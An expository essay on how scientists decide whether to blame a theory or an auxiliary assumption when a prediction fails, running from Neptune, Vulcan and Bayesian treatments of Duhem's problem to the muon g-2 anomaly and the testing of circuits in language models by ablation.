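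Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit nearest the sun moves slowly round the sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that this point moved 38 arcseconds per century further than he could explain, a figure later astronomers corrected to 43. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) He again suggested unknown matter, this time one or more small planets inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer said he had seen such a planet cross the sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers searched for the planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades but never confirmed a sighting.

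In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion without Vulcan. According to general relativity, the nearest point of an orbit advances in each revolution by the angle

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds.

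Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit because Neptune, then unknown, was pulling on it, so the proviso that no outside factor was acting was false. Mercury deviated because Newton's theory of gravity was itself wrong. Astronomers could not have learned this from the deviations alone. They had to see Neptune through a telescope and, for Mercury, they needed a rival theory, general relativity, that predicted the size of the deviation correctly.

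### A defence without an end

In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines an astronomer who never stops defending Newton's theory. A newly discovered planet strays from its calculated path. The astronomer suggests that another planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect, is disturbing it, and he applies for a grant to build a bigger one. When the new telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Success in any of these searches would have been celebrated as a triumph for Newton. Since they all fail, the astronomer either proposes another explanation or lets the matter be forgotten.

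Lakatos concluded that a theory like Newton's forbids an event only if no other factor anywhere in the universe influences it. A scientist can therefore always keep the theory by changing this condition, known as the ceteris paribus clause.

He thought this was normal in science. He argued that "All swans are white" would be a mere curiosity unless it meant that being a swan causes whiteness, and that a black swan would not refute the causal claim, because some other cause may have made it black. If this is right, a scientist who keeps a theory after a failed prediction may have done nothing wrong. But the astronomer in the story has evidently gone wrong somewhere, so a tester needs a way to distinguish his defence from Le Verrier's defence of Newton over Uranus.

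### Dividing the blame with probabilities

One proposal is to use Bayesian reasoning to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each assumption. In this approach, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. After an observation, she multiplies the probability of each possibility by its likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that possibility were true. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

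Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, discusses a calculation he first published in 1979 about the moon, which seemed to be speeding up very slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers hailed the result as a great success. Adams later found a mistake in the mathematics and showed that the theory explained only part of the effect. Most astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the assumption that tidal friction and other such influences were not changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers measured time by that rotation, so if the Earth was slowing down, the moon would appear to speed up.

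Dorling called this assumption the auxiliary hypothesis, though it resembles a proviso because it excludes disturbances. He supposed that a typical astronomer initially gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary a probability of 0.6, and considered them independent. The calculation then has four cases:

| What is true | Probability before | Likelihood of the observation | Product | Probability after |
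|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and auxiliary | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory only | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Auxiliary only | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.02006, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The theory's probability falls only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

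The first likelihood is 0 because the theory and the auxiliary together rule out the observed motion. If the auxiliary is false, an unknown disturbance is affecting the result, and Dorling put the chance that it would produce the right amount of acceleration at 1 in 20, or 0.05. If only the auxiliary is true, some rival to Newton's theory must explain the acceleration by itself. Dorling estimated that only a fiftieth of the total probability of such rivals belonged to ones that would make the moon speed up by roughly the right amount. He multiplied this by the same 1 in 20 to get 0.001.

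Dorling argued that the astronomers reacted rationally, given what they believed beforehand. Philosophers had often cited episodes like this as evidence that scientists are dogmatic.

### Why the rivals matter so much

The result depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.001. Suppose the rivals explained the moon's motion as well as an unknown disturbance would, so that this likelihood was also 0.05. The third product becomes 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, and the total 0.023. The theory's probability then falls to 0.018/0.023, or 0.78, and the auxiliary's rises to 0.003/0.023, or 0.13. If the rivals made the observation certain, with a likelihood of 1, the theory's probability would fall to 0.225 and the auxiliary's would rise to 0.75.

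A formula makes the pattern easier to see. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. Writing o for the odds before the observation and o′ for the odds after it, we get

o′(T) = o(T) / (1 + r × o(A))

where T is the theory and A is the auxiliary. The number r shows how many times as likely the observation is when only the auxiliary is true as it is when the auxiliary is false. With Dorling's figures, r is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 and the odds on the auxiliary are 1.5, so the odds on the theory fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.7.

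| Theory before | Auxiliary before | r | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

The last two rows are Dorling's own variations. In both, the auxiliary starts out more probable than the theory but still loses more probability when the prediction fails. He concluded that it is wrong to expect the least probable assumption to lose the most. Whether the theory's rivals could have predicted the failure matters more.

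He thought this is why a defence that is reasonable in physics is often unreasonable in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. Most rival theories had implied that they would rise, so r was large and Marx's theory lost much of its credibility. Whether a defence is reasonable can also change over time. Once general relativity implied the missing 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, it became much harder to blame unknown matter near the sun.

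### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens proposed a different calculation in 2001. A failed prediction refutes the combination of theory and auxiliary, but the observation may also support or undermine the theory in other ways. Strevens wanted to isolate the effect of refuting the combination. If the two assumptions are independent, the theory's new probability is then

p′(T) = p(T)(1 − p(A)) / (1 − p(T)p(A))

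With Dorling's starting figures, this is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. The result is the same as when the three remaining cases each had a likelihood of 0.05, because in both calculations the astronomer learns only that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true.

Under this formula, whichever assumption was less probable at the start always loses the larger share of its probability. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.13 and the auxiliary to 0.78. Dorling started from the same probabilities but got 0.56 for the theory and 0.067 for the auxiliary, so in his calculation the auxiliary loses the larger share.

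Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification assumes much more than it appears to. Scientists usually learn more from an observation than that a combination of theory and assumptions is false. The moon's acceleration, for example, also had a particular size and direction, which some rivals to Newton could explain better than others. Strevens replied that they had misunderstood his aim, and that he meant to isolate one part of the observation's effect without denying the rest.

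The reply defends the formula as an analysis of one part of the problem. An astronomer deciding what to believe still needs the whole effect. In Dorling's example, including the part that Strevens sets aside lowers the auxiliary's probability from 0.13 to 0.003. She therefore has to estimate how well the rivals explain what she saw.

### Testing each auxiliary separately

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objected to the whole approach, arguing that Dorling had shown which beliefs would justify blaming the auxiliary, but not that the auxiliary was at fault. Scientists who held the same beliefs with the theory and the auxiliary swapped would blame the theory, and their calculation would be equally valid. Mayo compared the exercise to a homework problem in which the student has to find probabilities that lead to a given answer.

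She also doubted the numbers. A probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of yet. Estimating the likelihoods also requires imagining how strongly astronomers would have expected the moon's acceleration before they knew about it.

Mayo argued that scientists who blame an auxiliary have to find separate evidence that it is false. She called a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would very probably fail were it false. Someone who blames tidal friction for the moon's motion needs a severe test of the claim that tidal friction is responsible. A scientist who believes firmly in Newton's theory and knows of no good rival would blame tidal friction even if it were negligible, so these beliefs do not amount to a severe test.

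Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a watch. Mayo accepted the comparison but pointed out that doctors can still test for one disease at a time. A doctor can use a throat swab to check for a streptococcal infection without listing every other possible cause of a sore throat. Scientists can also create conditions in which a suspected factor would very probably produce the unexpected result. If the result does not appear, the factor was not responsible.

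Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight passing near it. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the sun, and Newton's theory predicted half as much if light has mass. The astronomers first had to show that the bending was real and estimate its size. Even staunch defenders of Newton soon accepted their result, but some suspected that something other than gravity had added to the bending, such as gas around the sun refracting the light. Physicists could examine this possibility without first deciding between Newton and Einstein. For example, they could ask whether gas dense enough to do this would have slowed comets passing through it.

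Dorling's calculation can take account of such tests. Suppose an independent test had raised the probability of the auxiliary, that tidal friction was negligible, from 0.6 to 0.999. The same observation of the moon would have reduced the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.30 and the auxiliary's from 0.999 to 0.67. A Bayesian therefore has as much reason as Mayo to test the auxiliary separately. They disagree about what someone may conclude before the test. Tidal friction does slow the Earth's rotation, but astronomers needed further evidence to establish this.

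### When a rescue counts as progress

Scientists often cannot immediately test an auxiliary hypothesis that would rescue a theory, so they also need to judge it before all the evidence is in. Lakatos required it to lead to a new prediction. Rubin (2025) explains in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy* that Lakatos regarded a theory as falsified only when a better one had replaced it. The better theory has to account for the evidence that supported the old one and make further predictions that were improbable under the old one, and some of these predictions have to succeed. It may simply be the old theory with another auxiliary hypothesis.

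Le Verrier's rescue of Newton's theory meets this standard. He explained the known deviations in Uranus's orbit by proposing another planet, and he predicted where in the sky astronomers would see it. An unspecified "disturbance" would have explained the deviations without predicting anything else.

Vulcan was also a legitimate proposal, since astronomers could work out from it where to look. It failed because they did not find the planet. Lakatos applied the same test to whole series of theories. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only accommodate failures. The astronomer in his story makes new predictions each time, about a planet, a cloud and a magnetic field, but none of them succeeds.

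Lakatos's rule lets a tester compare two programmes by their results so far, but it doesn't specify how many failures or how much time should lead her to abandon one. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying away the energy that seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay. Physicists did not detect the particle, now called the neutrino, until 1956, so someone who had allowed the proposal only twenty years would have rejected it too early. Paul Feyerabend objected more generally that if scientists may wait for a programme to recover, they may always wait a little longer.

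### When a theory has earned a defence

When a prediction fails, a psychologist may defend the theory by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, the ceteris paribus clause or the way she set up the experiment. Paul Meehl, who described the crud factor, argued in another 1990 paper that she should do so only if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of correct predictions that would have been unlikely if the theory were false.

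A theory earns this credit when its predictions turn out right or nearly right in a way that would be a very surprising coincidence if the theory had no truth in it. A theory of the weather earns little by predicting rain sometime in April. It earns much more by predicting which days will be wet, and Meehl thought it would deserve credit even if it got one or two days wrong.

Newton's theory had a record of successful predictions before anyone proposed that an unseen planet was affecting the motion of Uranus. In 1758, for example, Alexis Clairaut used the theory to predict that Halley's comet would be closest to the sun in the middle of the following April. The comet reached that point on 13 March, about a month early in a 76-year orbit.

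Meehl suggested an index of how much credit a single prediction earns:

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

S is the width of the range of results possible without the theory, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is how far the actual result lies outside the allowed range. A correlation, for example, can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so S is 2. If a theory predicts a correlation between 0.30 and 0.40 and the result is 0.42, then C is 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94. If another theory predicts only that the correlation will be positive, and it is, then C is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, so this vague but correct prediction scores lower than the precise one that narrowly missed.

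The index is crude. Even if the first theory's correlation were −0.20, which has the wrong sign, C would be 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71. A tester would do better to compare precise predictions with one another than to use the index to decide whether a miss was close enough.

Meehl's condition is hard to meet in much of psychology, where theories usually predict only the direction of a difference. Because of the crud factor, a few correct predictions of this kind give a theory almost no support.

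A theory's past success can justify defending it when a prediction fails, but the defence may still turn out to be wrong. Newton's theory had at least as strong a record when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan as when he proposed Neptune. That record made it reasonable to look for Vulcan, but it was not evidence that Vulcan existed.

### Accepting the clause for the length of a test

A tester could try to avoid these judgements by agreeing beforehand to treat the ceteris paribus clause as true until the test is over. If she has also accepted the other auxiliary hypotheses and the prediction fails, the theory is the only assumption left to reject. Lakatos called this approach naive methodological falsificationism. Rubin argues that it is not legitimate, for three reasons.

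His first reason is that the clause is unrealistic, because nobody can reasonably accept that no other factor in the universe could produce a black swan. Accepting it also stops the tester from asking whether such a factor affected her result, which she should keep asking. His second reason is that she contradicts herself. She accepts during the test that nothing else matters, then studies other factors that might matter, as her colleagues have been doing all along. Rubin quotes Meehl's remark that if the clause were literally true in psychology, all other fields of psychology would already have finished their work.

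Rubin's remaining reason is that accepting the clause achieves nothing. Even people who accept it agree that they need not abandon a refuted theory in practice. To decide whether to keep working on the theory, they have to consider other causes again. They could have considered those causes from the start and looked for the best explanation of the result.

Popper, who demanded that theories be refutable, also thought testers should avoid such clauses. Rubin points out that Popper could do without them because he did not regard scientific theories as causal claims. A black swan refutes "all swans are white", whatever made it black.

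Rubin's objections are convincing against a tester who accepts the clause without checking anything, but weaker against one who has looked for disturbances and found none. Lakatos described a severe test of the clause, in which the tester specifies factors that might interfere, tests for each of them, and regards the clause as well supported if most turn out not to matter. The physicists at LIGO did this with magnetic fields, sounds and vibrations. Lakatos still considered it very risky to accept the clause after such a test, because the tester could reject a true theory. She can avoid that risk, without accepting the clause, by concluding only that the theory is false unless a factor she did not test interfered.

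The dispute affects how psychologists interpret failed replications. A large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and judged that only 39 per cent of the effects had replicated. The original results may have been false positives, or a hidden moderator, some unnoticed difference between the original study and the replication, may have changed the outcome. According to Rubin, researchers who accept the ceteris paribus clause tend to resist the second explanation, because it means that the replication did not refute the theory. Followers of Lakatos can propose a moderator and test it, much as a biologist might add "except in Australia" to the claim that being a swan causes whiteness.

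Rubin also holds that a follower of Lakatos should remain as confident as before in the theory's central claim after repeated failures to replicate. She should lose confidence only in the research programme, and only once the auxiliary hypotheses she used to explain those failures have failed as well. This is hard to reconcile with Dorling's formula, in which every failure that some rival could explain lowers the odds on the theory at least slightly, so that many failures can lower them substantially. A researcher may have good reason to keep working on a theory whose odds have fallen, but that is not a reason to believe it as firmly as before.

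### The magnetic moment of the muon

Physicists recently had to decide whether to blame a very successful theory or one ingredient of a calculation. The muon is a particle like the electron but about 207 times as heavy. It acts as a tiny magnet, and the number g expresses the strength of this magnet. In the simplest theory g is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon make it slightly larger. Physicists therefore study the quantity

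a = (g − 2) / 2

The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, predicts a value for *a*. If the measured value differs, particles missing from the theory may be responsible.

Physicists at Fermilab measured *a* by sending muons round a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. A muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference is proportional to *a*. When a muon decays, it emits a lighter particle whose direction indicates where the axis was pointing.

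The hardest part of the prediction is hadronic vacuum polarisation, the contribution of short-lived particles made of quarks. In 2020 physicists estimated it from experiments that measured how often colliding electrons and positrons produce such particles. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) recounts that the resulting prediction was about four standard deviations below the measured value. Many physicists saw this gap as a possible sign of unknown particles. Another method, lattice QCD, uses computers to calculate the effects of the strong force, which holds quarks together, on a grid of points in space and time. The first precise estimate by this method reduced the gap to about two standard deviations.

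The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, the international group that produces the standard prediction, switched to lattice calculations in its 2025 update, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues). The measured value below averages the available experiments, including Fermilab's final result, announced in June 2025. All values are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

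| | Value of a | Uncertainty | Gap from the measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 | 261.5 |
| Calculated, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 | 38.5 |
| Measured, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 | |

Physicists judge a gap by dividing it by the combined uncertainty. For the 2025 calculation, this uncertainty is √(62² + 14.5²), or about 64, so the gap is 0.6 standard deviations. The gap would be about 5.8 standard deviations with the 2020 calculation, more than the five that particle physicists normally require for a discovery. Better measurements had made the conflict look stronger, but a revised calculation then removed it. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the two estimates of the hadronic contribution as 6,931 and 7,132. The difference of 201 accounts for most of the 223 by which the whole prediction rose.

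These were still the standard values in 2026. In *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) write that their lattice calculation completely eliminated the conflict. The Fermilab physicists are more cautious in their *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026). They find their measurement fully compatible with the new prediction, but think a firm comparison is impossible until someone explains why the two ways of estimating the hadronic contribution disagree.

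That disagreement is now the anomaly. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller part of the hadronic contribution. Their lattice result differed by 4.6 standard deviations from estimates based on collision experiments, after they excluded one recent experiment, CMD-3, from those estimates. The collision experiments also disagree with one another so much that the 2025 update did not average them. Physicists who accept the lattice value therefore still have to find out what went wrong in the older experiments or in how others used their data, which requires the kind of separate test that Mayo demanded.

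The agreement between prediction and measurement does not exclude unknown particles either. The calculation is about four times less precise than the measurement, so a particle that changed a by 40 units could easily go unnoticed. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) estimate in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* that the prediction must become four times more precise before physicists can make full use of the measurement.

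## Testing a claimed circuit by intervening on a neural network

Researchers can switch off any part of a neural network, whereas physicists who study the muon cannot switch off the strong force to see how much it contributes to *a*. But the later parts of the network still need inputs, so researchers have to choose replacements for the missing activations, and that choice can heavily affect the test's result.

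### What a circuit claim must state

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation of a network to be causal and falsifiable. To be causal in their sense, it must trace an unbroken chain of steps from the input to the output, so a correlation between a neuron and a behaviour is not enough. To be falsifiable, it must make predictions that could turn out wrong. "This network has a circuit for names" does neither. A claim about a circuit can fail a test only if it specifies:

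1. the behaviour, with a score for how strongly the network shows it
2. the inputs on which the circuit produces the behaviour
3. the parts of the circuit, and the connections between them if the claim covers those
4. what happens to everything outside the circuit during the test.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes how researchers usually arrive at such a claim. They choose a behaviour, a set of inputs and a score, decide how finely to divide the network, and then remove one piece after another for as long as the score holds up. This can take a long time even in a small network. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, with about 32,000 connections between them because each part can affect all later ones through the residual stream.

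The fourth item plays the same role as Hempel's proviso, because it determines which outside influences the test leaves in place. If researchers choose it only after seeing the scores, they can pick whichever procedure makes their circuit look best. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that an explanation be hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make it fit the data worse or become more complicated. A circuit claim does not meet this requirement if its test procedure is not fixed.

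Even a complete claim can predict a network's output correctly but misdescribe the steps that produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts also match the network's. Most published faithfulness scores measure only outputs.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

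*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small uses it to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

Their score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. A logit is the number a language model computes for each token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts, but its average probability was only 49 per cent, because the network can rank "Mary" above "John" and still give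 some third word a higher probability. This would explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent on the same task.

Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the network, and measured how much the logit difference changed. Replacing any of three heads in the last few layers lowered it sharply. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Replacing either of two other heads raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues suspected that these two heads help the network avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

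The researchers then asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary", and found four heads that turn them away from "John". Another step back, they found the heads that detect the repetition. The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
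| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Some of their experiments tested the circuit's proposed steps as well as which parts belong to it. The heads that detect the repetition could pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. When the researchers altered the position information, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they altered the output of the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8 per cent as large. The heads that detect the repetition therefore mostly pass on the position.

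The account, in which the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, also predicted that repeating "Mary" as well would cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts. The wrong name then ranked above the right one in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the mistakes. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

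Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in all of these tests, so their claim is only that these 26 heads choose the right name with the help of MLPs whose role nobody had worked out. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the network unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions in the sentence where they had no claimed role. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full network's score.

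Researchers now often use a more general formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the score that remains when researchers ablate the circuit too. Suppose a circuit scores 3.1 and the full model 3.6. If the baseline is 0, faithfulness is 3.1/3.6, or 86 per cent. If the baseline is 1, faithfulness is (3.1 − 1)/(3.6 − 1), or 81 per cent. The second figure is lower because it excludes the part of the score that the network reaches without the circuit. Wang and colleagues in effect used a baseline of 0, which is reasonable if a network without any of these heads would favour neither name.

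The same formula works for other scores. Khadka compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Faithfulness is then

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence between the circuit and the full model, and KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. If these are 0.3 and 2.0, faithfulness is 85 per cent. This is the general formula with −KL as the score, since the full model's divergence from itself is 0.

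Faithfulness can also exceed 100 per cent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for processing ambiguous sentences that score 348 per cent in one model and 7 per cent in another. A score of 348 per cent is not a success, because the circuit should match the network. Scores above 100 per cent can happen when researchers leave out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

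### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagined a network with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Someone who finds only one of them will measure a faithfulness of 100 per cent. To expose the omission, they proposed removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full network and comparing what is left. A circuit C in a model M is complete if

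|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of the circuit's parts, where F is the average score. Suppose that each of the two imaginary circuits scores 3.6. If K is the whole of the one that the researcher found, her circuit has nothing left and scores 0, but the network still scores 3.6.

Nobody can check every set, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then entire classes such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then built up sets one part at a time, always adding the part that widened the gap most. They found gaps of up to 3.09 this way, which is 87 per cent of the full network's score. (The circuit's faithfulness was also 87 per cent, by coincidence.) The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition. They could not make sense of most of the sets they found through this search, which mixed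 heads from several classes.

Their third criterion, minimality, excludes unnecessary parts. A part v passes if there is some set K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is needed because removing one of two interchangeable parts may have no effect until the other is gone too. Every part of the circuit changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the full network's. This is a lenient test, because the researchers could choose a different K for each part to bring out its effect, and 1 per cent is only 0.04 on the logit scale. It shows that no part is idle, but some may matter very little.

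They tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the circuit of 26 heads. Tests with random sets and entire classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### What to put in place of the other parts

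*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual replacements for an activation as zero, an average and the value from another input. Researchers also call activation patching "resampling" when they use it to ablate.

A hypothetical example shows how these differ. Suppose a head outside the circuit outputs 9 if the prompt mentions Mary first and 11 if it mentions John first. A later part of the network works properly only if this number is close to 10. The current prompt mentions Mary first.

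| Replacement | Value | What the researcher assumes | How it can create an unusual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero means "no contribution" | Later parts may receive a value far outside the usual range |
| Mean | 10 | Whatever stays the same across the reference prompts is not part of the behaviour | The average may be a value that the head never produces |
| Resampled | 11 | Any value that the head produces on the other prompts would do equally well | Information from one sentence mixes with information from another |

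Zero ablation would make the later part break down even though the order of the names is irrelevant to it. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. Averaging over the reference prompts removes only what varies between them and keeps what they have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

The choice of reference prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Every test prompt repeats one name, so a mean over the test prompts would have kept information about this repetition. They also computed a separate mean for each template to preserve the grammar of the sentence.

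Resampling avoids values that a head never produces, but it can introduce misleading information. If the other prompt mentions John first, the replaced head carries information about the wrong order while the other parts carry information about the right one, a combination that no single sentence would produce.

Zero ablation corresponds roughly to an exclusive clause in a law, since it requires the rest of the network to contribute nothing. Mean ablation corresponds roughly to a comparative clause, since it holds the contribution of the rest of the network constant across prompts. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction.

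### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices matter. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, and which positions in the sentence to ablate. They can ablate either the circuit or everything else. They can also reverse the test by starting from an altered prompt and restoring activations from the original one. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all of these choices the same way.

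They then tested the circuit for indirect object identification again:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness substantially.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating outside parts at every position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more reference prompts raised it.
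- Prompts that mention the repeated name first gave higher scores than prompts that mention it second.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so a test that ablates all other connections fits their claim best. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent.

Faithfulness, the circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's, depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose that on one prompt the full model scores 4 and the circuit 3, and on another the full model scores 0.5 and the circuit 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives much higher figures for the same circuit. Faithfulness also varied widely from prompt to prompt,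 with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the network on average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose workings were known because other researchers had compiled them from short programs. One of these transformers calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which part of the network needs. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the information and the connection appears essential.

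An earlier study compared the results of three automatic search methods that relied on resampling with the circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used the circuit for resampling as the correct answer instead, and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, as the third already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as the set of prompts. For indirect object identification, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides that a name comes next. Mean ablation suits those who want to know only how the network picks the name. Different replacements can therefore reasonably give different circuits, but not every difference is justified in this way. Whether one divides before or after averaging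 has nothing to do with what the network does, so researchers should settle it before the test.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits in ordinary networks are hard to isolate partly because almost every neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks in which most connections have a strength of exactly zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one connection in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

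For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that gave the correct answer a probability of about 86 per cent when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activation over the training data. The resulting circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predict text equally well. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance collapsed. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary under mean ablation.

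The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another indicates which kind of mark opened it. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.

Another circuit distinguishes a simple list from a list inside a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the full network and in ordinary networks of similar ability.

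The researchers averaged over all their training data because a narrower comparison can hide parts of a circuit. In one task, the network has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The test prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name but give the variable a different type. If researchers resample from the other prompt in a pair, the name stays the same, so the test misses the parts of the circuit that track the name. In early experiments, circuits scored well on this test much more easily, but the researchers found them unsatisfying.

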